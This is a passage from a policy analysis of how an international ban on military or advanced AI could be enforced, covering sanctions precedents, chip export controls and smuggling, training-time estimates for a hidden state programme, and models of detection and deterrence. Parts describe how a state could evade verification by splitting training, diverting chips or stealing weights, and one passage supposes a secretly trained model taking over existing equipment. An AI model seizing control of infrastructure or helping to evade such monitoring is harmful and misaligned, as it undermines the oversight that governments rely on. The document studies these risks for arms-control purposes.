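After an inspectorate finds a violation, governments have to adopt sanctions and enforce them, and the programme is unaffected until it runs short of something it needs. These stages can be far apart. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 661 (1990)* imposed an almost complete trade embargo. On 25 August, *Resolution 665 (1990)* authorised navies to stop ships to enforce it. In December, CIA director William Webster told Congress that the sanctions had cut off more than 90% of Iraq's imports and 97% of its exports. Iraq still held Kuwait until a US-led coalition drove its army out in February 1991.

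The UN Security Council could impose sanctions four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait because the invasion was in plain view and no permanent member wanted to shield Iraq. A breach of an AI ban would be much less visible, and the offender might be a permanent member.

### The veto

To impose sanctions that bind every UN member, the Security Council needs nine votes in favour from its 15 members and none against from the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. An accused permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

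Governments can also impose sanctions without the UN Security Council. The United States restricted chip exports to Russia on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia vetoed a Council resolution on the invasion the next day. National sanctions can be faster than the UN's, but companies in countries that have not joined them remain free to trade.

### How snapback got round the veto

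The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a clause, known as snapback, that let its members restore UN sanctions without a new vote to impose them. The Council had adopted those sanctions in six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, and it lifted them under the deal. Resolution 2231 set out how they could return:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
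2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president has to propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution.
4. If it has not passed within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return automatically.

Because the vote is on continuing the relief, any permanent member that wants sanctions can restore them by vetoing the relief, and a permanent member that opposes sanctions cannot use its veto to block them. The 30 days also leave time to bargain, since the state that sent the notification can withdraw it, as the law firm Skadden explains in *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025).

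Britain, France and Germany used the clause on 28 August 2025. Their right to do so was due to expire in October (Arms Control Association, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, and a week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the sanctions until 18 April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, 30 days after the notification (UN statement quoted in AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

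Enforcement has gone much worse. The committee meant to oversee the sanctions had not met in the year after they returned, Arab News reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Russia and China say the sanctions lapsed in October 2025 and have kept the committee from working. They also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that was to monitor violations, and on 17 September 2026 vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Eleven of the 15 Security Council members had voted for the extension.

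The sanctions still have some force, because many governments treat them as binding and the EU and Britain have restored their own. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a possible monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024. But such a team could not make Russia or China stop trading with Iran.

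### Whether an AI agreement could copy it

The snapback mechanism in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal restored UN sanctions that already existed. An AI agreement would have to create sanctions in advance, for example by listing the goods that every party must stop selling to a violator, and then suspend them for as long as each party complied. Russia and China accepted snapback because it could be used only against Iran. Under an AI agreement, each permanent member of the UN Security Council would have to give up its veto over sanctions against itself, which none has ever done.

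The drafters would also need to choose more carefully what triggers the sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, one government's belief that Iran had broken the deal was enough. In MIRI's draft treaty, where the United States and China would at first be the only Council members, the same rule would let either punish the other at will. If a finding by the inspectorate triggered the sanctions instead, an innocent state would have some protection from a rival's accusation. The Council could still stop the sanctions, but only if its members agreed to do so.

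Disputes over who may use the clause can also undermine it. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, telling the Council in a letter that Resolution 2231 still gave it that right (UN, 2020). Thirteen Council members rejected this and the sanctions did not return, according to a statement by opponents of the 2025 snapback (Iran International, *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*). In 2025 Iran argued that the three European states had lost the right through their own conduct and had also skipped the deal's dispute procedure (bne IntelliNews, *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*). That procedure could take 35 days, which would have more than doubled the wait. An AI agreement could avoid both arguments by making the finding the only condition for using the clause.

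A more practical version might bypass the Security Council. Because the chip supply depends on a few companies, a handful of governments could write into their own laws an export ban that takes effect as soon as the inspectorate reports a violation. This would work best against a state that imports all its chips. It would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own, and very hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips the ban would cover.

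### What sanctions could withhold

A state that has already installed its chips needs few further imports to finish a training run. The table gives rough judgements of how soon losing each import would slow the state's AI programme.

| Withheld | Earliest effect on an installed site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute abroad | Days to months, if the programme uses any | A provider can close an account at once, but the law may allow it time |
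| Foreign staff | Days to weeks, if the programme employs any | Governments can order their citizens to stop work |
| New chips | Months | The chips already there keep running |
| Money | Months to years | The owner has already paid for the building and chips |
| Spare parts | Years | Few chips fail, and technicians can reuse parts |
| Chipmaking tools | Years | Existing factories continue to produce |

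Staff restrictions can work fast. In October 2022 a US rule barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But a secret military project would probably employ only its own country's citizens.

A ban on new chips prevents growth in computing capacity. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and its owner planned to add another 100,000 at a steady rate over a year (both figures are invented). Without the new chips, the site would do only about 4% less computing than planned in the first month, but a third less over the whole year. A training run that needs 29 days on the original 100,000 chips would finish on time.

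Financial sanctions would also come late. A site drawing 200 MW that cost roughly $5.7 billion to build would spend about $140 million a year on electricity, assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government can pay that bill in its own currency without involving foreign banks. Sanctions would raise the cost of expansion, though. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, tentatively estimates in *Why America Wins* that existing export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

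Spare parts matter even less in the short run. Even if sanctions and heavy use raised the chip failure rate to 9% a year, twenty times the replacement rate at the American supercomputing centre, a site would still have about 83% of its chips after two years. Other parts, such as network equipment, could fail sooner, but a state that expected sanctions could stock up on them.

Withholding chipmaking tools takes longest to work and may do the most lasting damage. American controls on these tools are one reason Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than its customers wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei was probably stuck with an older generation of chipmaking, 7 nanometres,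 and so could not improve its chips as quickly as its American rivals.

Sanctions also push the target to replace what it can no longer buy. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share would rise even if foreign chips merely stopped arriving, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a larger total. But an export ban becomes less of a threat as a country makes more of its own chips.

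### The American rule on rented compute

A recent US export rule is testing how quickly a government can withhold compute. An AI agreement might use the same tool, although this rule does not punish a treaty violation. The Commerce Department released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in US export law. One H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites.

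The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre operator needs permission to start using them for restricted customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain it (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). If an AI agreement combined the same grace period with a 30-day snapback, rented compute could remain available for 120 days after the trigger, long enough for four of the 29-day training runs in the earlier invented example.

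Some companies acted before the deadline. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern but before the rule came out, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The Chinese developer Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, and by 26 November Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Suppliers that fear losing access to American chips may therefore enforce a rule before the government does.

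The effect on AI models will take longer to appear. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that this could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas compute, and that its next flagship model might slip to the middle of 2027. Zhipu, another developer, may delay its model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. American companies have added to the rule's effect by making it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes a possible increase in China's lag, from between three and six months to about nine, to these limits on distillation.

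ChinaTalk tries to isolate the rule's effect on compute, measuring delay as how much later Chinese companies reach a given level of compute than they would have without the rule. In its model, every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops causes a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore cause a delay of five to six months, but only after the rule had been in effect for two years. The largest uncertainty is how much compute the rule will stop. Licences have no fixed criteria, and operators could abuse the exemption for compute used only to recommend products or videos. But about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese customers is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, which should make enforcement easier.

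These estimates apply to a whole industry, and sanctions would slow a secret military programme less. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips are about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. That leaves roughly 2.4 million under Chinese control. A programme that needed 100,000, about 4% of that total, could take them from civilian companies, which would face the shortage instead.

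### Smuggled chips

A ban on chip exports to China, in force since 2022, shows how many chips can still get through. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They first added up the chips that indictments and news reports said had gone missing from legal supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. They then multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by each seller's likely volume and adjusted for chips that bypassed the market, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody observed.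 Investigators might have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of it, which accounts for much of the wide range in the estimates.

Smuggling also grew as the controls became stricter, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, smugglers brought in enough chips for a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents every 76 days. The chips went to multiple buyers, and many sales were small. But people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that China had built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, though far fewer than its developers needed.

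A small weapons project could need much less computing power. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, but researchers developed many of the technical innovations behind leading models using less than one server's capacity.

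Fewer chips would leak through if more governments enforced the ban. C4ADS traced 50 illicit shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, which might check such cargo more carefully if a treaty required it. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, which could also help. Neither measure would recover chips already inside the country.

### How often sanctions succeed

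The best-known figures on how often sanctions succeed come from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and their colleagues at the Peterson Institute, an economic research centre in Washington. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), they examined 204 cases, most of them from the twentieth century, and judged 70 (34%) at least partly successful. The success rate was 51% when sanctions were meant to bring about a modest change of policy, 31% when they were meant to weaken a country's military and 21% when they were meant to stop a military adventure.

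They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what was demanded and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted 9 or more as a success. The political scientist Robert Pape objected that this gave sanctions credit for results that had other causes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to military force, found no evidence in eight that the target had given in, classed six as trade disputes and considered three impossible to judge.

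Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could succeed without force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions had helped. Pape's question is more relevant to an AI ban if governments want to avoid a war. His count implies that they should not expect sanctions alone to make a determined state stop. Both counts may understate how well threats work, because a government that gives in when others threaten sanctions may never appear among the cases, which leaves the more stubborn governments in the sample.

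Even successful sanctions are slow. In the earlier edition, they lasted about three years on average, while failed ones lasted about eight. Governments usually lift sanctions once they succeed and may keep failed ones for decades, so this difference does not show that short sanctions work better.

These figures mostly measure whether a government changed its mind. Sanctions can also deprive a weapons programme of what it needs even if the government remains defiant. George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Containing Iraq: Sanctions Worked* (2004) that the embargo on Iraq did this after 1991 by keeping out the money and materials Saddam Hussein needed to rebuild his arsenal. The embargo took years to do this, and ordinary Iraqis suffered severely. It could work only because war and inspections had already destroyed much of what Iraq had, so the country needed imports to rebuild.

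An AI programme with a full data centre already has most of what sanctions could withhold. The threat to withhold chips is strongest before a state has bought them. Once the chips are running, the government can weigh the harm from sanctions against what it expects to gain by finishing, and if it needs only a few more weeks, it has little reason to stop.

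## How soon a hidden programme could gain a decisive advance

If sanctions come too late to stop a forbidden training run, the danger depends on what the state can do with the finished model, and how soon. When training ends, the state has the model's weights, but its army is no stronger than the day before. Other states therefore still have some time before the model could give it a military advantage.

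Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as unrivalled dominance, with competitors greatly outmatched militarily. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Delaney's definition is much like the decisive advance that a ban is meant to prevent. Under this definition, the leader would almost certainly win a conflict but might still suffer heavy losses, such as cities destroyed by the few nuclear missiles it failed to eliminate. Delaney uses a separate term, overwhelming strategic advantage, for a lead that would let a state get its way with almost no harm to itself.

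Both kinds of lead depend on the gap between rivals rather than on a fixed level of technology. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring supremacy, because the gap would be too small. A drone that recognises tanks slightly better than anyone else's might therefore violate a ban without bringing its owner close to a decisive advance.

### From a trained model to a stronger army

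To gain a decisive advance, a state has to train a capable model, improve it until it is well ahead of its rivals' models, build it into its forces, and produce enough equipment for the lead to matter in a war. These steps can overlap, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

A large training site is hard to hide, but the model trained there can easily be kept secret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three scenarios for what might happen once a Chinese company has a model as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding security flaws in software. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and the rest of the world hears only rumours of what it can do.

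Improving the model would be even harder to notice, because researchers would use the same chips in the same building, and electricity use and satellite images would change little. Yet a programme could go from slightly behind its rivals to well ahead of them at this stage.

Armies leave more traces when they start to use AI, because they have to buy things and train people. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024, and found which AI tools the forces wanted for command, surveillance and targeting. Reuters similarly surveyed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It also described a vehicle made by the state arms maker Norinco that uses a DeepSeek model and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

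China published these documents when no ban existed. A government breaking a ban would keep such purchases secret, but it could arouse suspicion if it suddenly stopped publishing notices.

Production is the most visible step if the new weapons are physical. Suppose a decisive force needed a million drones and the state's factories could make 5,000 a day (both figures are invented). Production would take 200 days, and the state would also need motors, batteries, explosives, storage and operators.

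Hacking requires almost none of these visible steps. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. The AI company XBow had topped a ranking of people and firms that find software flaws for a reward, having found more than any human. A state that trained a better model of this kind could use it within days. The first military benefit of a hidden programme might therefore come before any of the visible steps, though it would not necessarily be decisive.

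### How long the training would take

The time for a training run follows from the number of operations it needs and the speed of the chips:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share in use)

The share in use allows for the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other. The largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the limit in the earlier invented example. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a share of 40% gives the same useful speed as before, 4 × 10¹⁴. For 100,000 chips:

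5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

That estimate is already old. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest run a year after it would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. The table shows both cases.

| H100-equivalents | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 4 years | About 16 years |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 19 months |
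| 500,000 | 29 days | 116 days |
| 1,500,000 | 10 days | 39 days |

A site with 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could not keep up with the leading developers by training models their way, because they would be several generations ahead by the time it finished the smaller run. A programme with 500,000 chips could match the 2025 model within a month, but it would need a data centre half the size of Stargate Abilene, or several smaller ones.

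Winning a race against a country that is trying hard would also take much more than matching one model. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that a US national project with $244 billion of investment a year for three years could carry out a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At the speed assumed here, a hidden programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 19 years for the same run.

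### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers only the final run. Developers first run many smaller experiments to choose a design, and some large runs fail. If a programme spent twice as much compute on experiments as on the final run (an invented ratio), a site with 100,000 chips would need 434 days for the whole project, compared with 145 for the final run alone.

A state might split training between several small sites, which are harder to detect. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model's weights over slower connections, so the chips would probably spend more time waiting. If the share of their computing capacity in use fell from 40% to 20%, training would take twice as long. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate of about $441 million for secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released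 in 2024. The paper suggests that auditors could look for buyers who split a large order for computing equipment into small ones, as banks look for customers who split large deposits to avoid reporting rules.

Theft would save a hidden programme far more time than splitting up the work would add. A state that stole another country's weights could skip training and would need only enough chips to run the model. Lohn says China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently but are growing. When he testified, Anthropic had not made Mythos generally available, so China could find out what the model could do only by stealing it. He says thieves might also want the algorithms, the chips, or the unwritten knowledge of how to train a model. The leading companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which military hackers could use even without the model that found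 them.

A state that steals a model can at best match the developer it stole from. To gain a decisive advance, it would still have to improve the model faster than the developer did, or use it in ways that the developer's country had given up under the ban.

Better algorithms are the hardest factor to predict. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, a site with 10,000 chips could do in 145 days what now takes it four years. Large changes of this sort have happened before. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, researchers in 2006 considered it very difficult to train neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, with more than two hidden layers of calculation. Today's leading models have many more. The training times in the table are reasonable estimates for known methods, but a secret breakthrough could make the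 actual times far shorter.

### How AI 2040 estimates a hidden programme

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate the whole path, including research and improvement. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The project describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move them to data centres that both governments can audit.

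The plan depends on how many chips a cheating government could keep out of this system. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the project expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that could be in secret use. The project's own estimate, with 80% confidence, is that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, does so competently, and avoids leaving unambiguous evidence.

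These shares are of a future chip stock far larger than today's. In the story, about 200 million H100-equivalents exist at the start of 2029, and China's hidden programme has around 500,000 of them, or 0.25%. The project's median estimate of how many China could divert was higher, at 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone would later discover them.

The same shares of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. By the method above, 20,000 chips would take two years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 280,000 would take about 52 days.

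More than 1.4% of chips might escape notice. The roughly one million chips without a traceable owner are about 5% of the current total, and the estimated 660,000 smuggled into China are more than twice the upper figure of 280,000. A government could start building a hidden stock by collecting smuggled chips from their many buyers. The AI Futures Project's lower range depends on competent American enforcement, which the record so far does not support.

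Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments need to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start of an agreement, if no chips can enter unmonitored channels after that. The hidden stock of chips would then shrink and age every year, while the monitored stock could keep growing.

The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to be slow mainly because it would have little compute, which the group considers a key driver of progress. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to achieve an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a decisive advantage.

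### Objections to the ten-year estimate

In the scenario, the agreement takes full effect in 2030, about a year before unrestricted competition would have produced superintelligence. Yet the hidden project seems to need until about 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. One reader found this baffling and asked why one year's work would take more than ten years, especially since the hidden project could read the research that the agreement requires laboratories to publish.

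A hidden project would be slow largely because it has much less compute. If progress depended on compute alone, a project with a two-hundredth of the world's research chips would need 200 years to do what all the open laboratories do in one. A single company with a tenth of those chips (an illustrative share) would have 20 times as many as the hidden project. A delay of a decade is therefore plausible, even with considerable help from published ideas or good ideas of the project's own.

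Another critic argued that restricting giant data centres might offer little protection, because researchers who remain free to talk to each other could discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. A third participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small laboratories are unlikely to find such an algorithm.

This dispute is unsettled, and Scher's evidence supports both sides. Small experiments produced many of the innovations behind leading models, but many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. The AI Futures Project wants most progress under its plan to come from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an idea but not a data centre.

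The hidden project's chips would more likely become outdated than stop working. One critic believes the project would be less dangerous than the scenario implies, because AI chips mostly break after about five years and a project with no new supply would slowly shut down. But the replacement rate at the American supercomputing centre is only 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 96% of the chips would still work after ten years, and even at 9% a year, almost 40% would.

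The same critic's stronger argument is that a superintelligence would have to use robots to build factories, chips and drones, unless it could build an army of invisible machines in a basement. Other states would notice the construction and could respond. They would notice it most easily in a world that had given up advanced computing. In the world of *AI 2040*, which has huge monitored data centres and a large robot industry, a secretly trained model might instead take over existing equipment.

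The AI Futures Project replies that a hidden project would be more dangerous in a world without advanced computing. A project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while everyone else's AI keeps improving. If everyone else has stopped, it might make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient in a decade and come within a few years of fully automating AI research.

A ban on all AI development would let even a slow violator pull ahead, because its rivals would have stopped. A ban on only military uses would leave rivals with civilian models, chips and engineers that they could turn to defence if they discovered a violation. Violations of this narrower ban would be harder to prove, but the violator would also gain less from them.

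The ten-year figure describes a race to superintelligence under a strict agreement that does not exist, and the scenario's authors disagreed about hidden projects, so the figure should not be applied directly to a ban on military AI. Useful military AI, such as software that guides drones or finds security flaws, needs much less compute and could be ready much sooner.

### How fast AI is improving now

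Recent measurements suggest that a hidden programme would not have to wait long for better models. METR, an American organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of task models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task in METR's tests that models complete 80% of the time.

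The length of tasks that models can complete grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days. But the best models have almost reached the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable, and in spring 2026 it could say only that an early version of Mythos had reached at least 16 hours. In March it also corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. The tests use well-defined tasks on a computer, so an increase in task length does not mean that military strength grows at the same rate.

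AI companies also report how much of their own research AI now does. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

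These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast research advances. Anthropic itself found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress in September 2026. One likely reason is that even when code takes an hour to write instead of a week, researchers still have to wait for chips to test it. A hidden programme, with fewer chips than the leading companies, would wait longer.

Many people in the industry nevertheless expect the pace to increase. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The appeal is evidence of what these employees expect, but they could be wrong about the timing.

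A secret military programme might not share in this progress. The leading companies have far more chips, and many of the best researchers want to work for them. But a secret programme could use commercial AI tools, or models that anyone can download, to write its code.

### Whether a small lead would grow

The argument for a sudden decisive advance starts with automated research. Delaney explains that once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, each better model helps to produce the next one sooner. A small initial lead could then grow rapidly, because chip production and efficiency can still increase enormously. The leader could disrupt rivals' AI projects while it built up its own economy and armed forces, and it might invent new kinds of weapon.

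A simple example shows what this argument requires. Suppose a single number could measure AI capability, and that one state is twice as capable as its rival. If both double their capability every four months, the leader stays exactly twice as capable. If automation cuts the leader's doubling time to two months while the rival's stays at four, the leader will be 16 times as capable after a year. A lead grows only if the leader also improves faster than its rivals. (All these figures are invented.)

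A hidden programme will usually have difficulty gaining a decisive advance because its competitors have more chips. If they also automate their research, they are likely to improve faster, and the programme will fall further behind. To gain a decisive advance, it would need either a breakthrough it could keep secret or competitors that had stopped development because of the ban.

Rivals can also catch up. Delaney notes that if progress is fairly gradual, or if a laggard can steal the leader's weights late in the process, no state may get far enough ahead to dominate the others. The laggard might still lack the chips to use a stolen model as widely as its owner does. Delaney expects that even rapid self-improvement would take months to years, which would probably give a rival's intelligence services time to notice. This is reasonable for a large American company that China watches closely,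 but much less so for a programme whose existence is secret.

Nuclear weapons would make even a large lead hard to use. To be safe from retaliation, the leader would have to disable nearly all of an opponent's arsenal before the opponent could respond. Governments can protect nuclear command systems from hacking by keeping them physically separate from outside networks. Delaney considers a more speculative attack, in which tiny drones set off explosions to block missile launchers, and thinks it would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. Nuclear arsenals therefore protect the states that have them and perhaps their allies. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally could face a decisive advance much sooner, and from a much smaller lead.

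Another objection is that armies take a long time to make good use of new technology. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares AI to electricity, which made other equipment more useful but was not itself a weapon. She questions whether a state that develops very capable AI will inevitably succeed in adopting it throughout its armed forces. She cites research by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help most with planning, logistics and organization, but not to replace human judgement in the confusion of war.

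She also mentions Edward Geist's argument that AI could make deception more effective. Better analysis of satellite images would help an attacker find hidden missiles, but the defender could use AI to create more convincing decoys. If both sides improve, the attacker may be no more certain than before that it has found every missile.

Lonergan mainly discusses technology that already exists, so her argument is strongest for the next few years. It is weaker for a superintelligence that could itself redesign an army's procedures and train its officers. Even then, soldiers would have to trust the system's advice before acting on it, and a government that had developed it in secret would have had few chances to test it in realistic exercises.

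Factories could be an even slower step. An engineer with long experience of industrial sites, responding to *AI 2040*, argued that AI researchers underestimate ordinary manufacturing problems. Folding sheet metal, for example, is a basic factory task but very hard to automate. The engineer argued that factories that build more factories would take years to get running even on aggressive assumptions, partly because of permits and raw material supplies. The AI Futures Project expects that once AI can fully automate its own research, it will soon solve the remaining problems in robotics.

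If the engineer is right, a state that wants to overpower its rivals with robots and drones will have to build for years where satellites can see it, however quickly its models improve. Other governments would then have another chance to discover the programme even if they had missed the models' training. They would get no such warning of an attack on power grids, communications or military computers, which could come from a data centre they had never found.

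## Whether to wait for the inspectors' finding

When a cue suggests that a rival has a hidden programme, a government must either wait for the inspectors' finding and risk the programme finishing first, or act on the cue alone and risk punishing a state that has kept the agreement. Two simple models with invented figures help to show how the quantities behind this choice affect each other, but they do not predict a real case.

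### The chance that sanctions arrive in time

Suppose that cues about a hidden programme appear at random, r times a year on average. The programme needs A years to gain a decisive advance, and sanctions slow it D years after a cue, so D is the time to effect. Sanctions arrive in time only if the first cue appears during the programme's first A − D years. If cues appear at a constant average rate, the chance that none appears in T years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The chance that sanctions arrive in time is therefore:

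1 − e^(−r(A − D)) if A is greater than D, and zero otherwise

Suppose a programme needs two years, cues appear once every two years on average (r = 0.5), and sanctions take effect nine months after a cue. For sanctions to take effect before the programme finishes, the first cue has to appear within 15 months, or 1.25 years. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.625), or 46%. The table shows how the result changes.

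| Case | Cues a year (r) | Programme needs (A) | Sanctions bite after (D) | Chance they are in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 2 years | 9 months | 46% |
| Faster process | 0.5 | 2 years | 3 months | 58% |
| Twice as many cues | 1 | 2 years | 9 months | 71% |
| Both improvements | 1 | 2 years | 3 months | 83% |
| Programme delayed by six months | 0.5 | 2.5 years | 9 months | 58% |

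Doubling the number of cues helps more here than speeding up the process. Even instant sanctions would raise the chance only to 63%, because often nobody notices the programme. For a one-year programme, speeding up the process helps more. Doubling the cues raises the chance from 12% to 22%, while cutting the delay to three months raises it to 31%. If the programme needs nine months or less, more cues help only if the process also gets faster.

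Delaying the programme by six months has the same effect as speeding up the process by six months, because only the difference between A and D matters. A temporary shutdown of the suspect site can therefore make up for a slow inspection.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that every cue leads to sanctions. If inspectors confirm only 80% of true cues, the useful rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 a year and the chance falls from 46% to 39%. Its constant rate is also unrealistic, because a large building site produces more evidence than a finished data centre.

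### How much detection it takes to deter cheating

A low chance of stopping a programme may still discourage a state from starting one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same formula to a government deciding whether to cheat. In Gan's main example, two countries have paused the development of leading AI models, and the weaker one would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. If inspectors discover secret work at a rate of m findings a month, their chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−12m).

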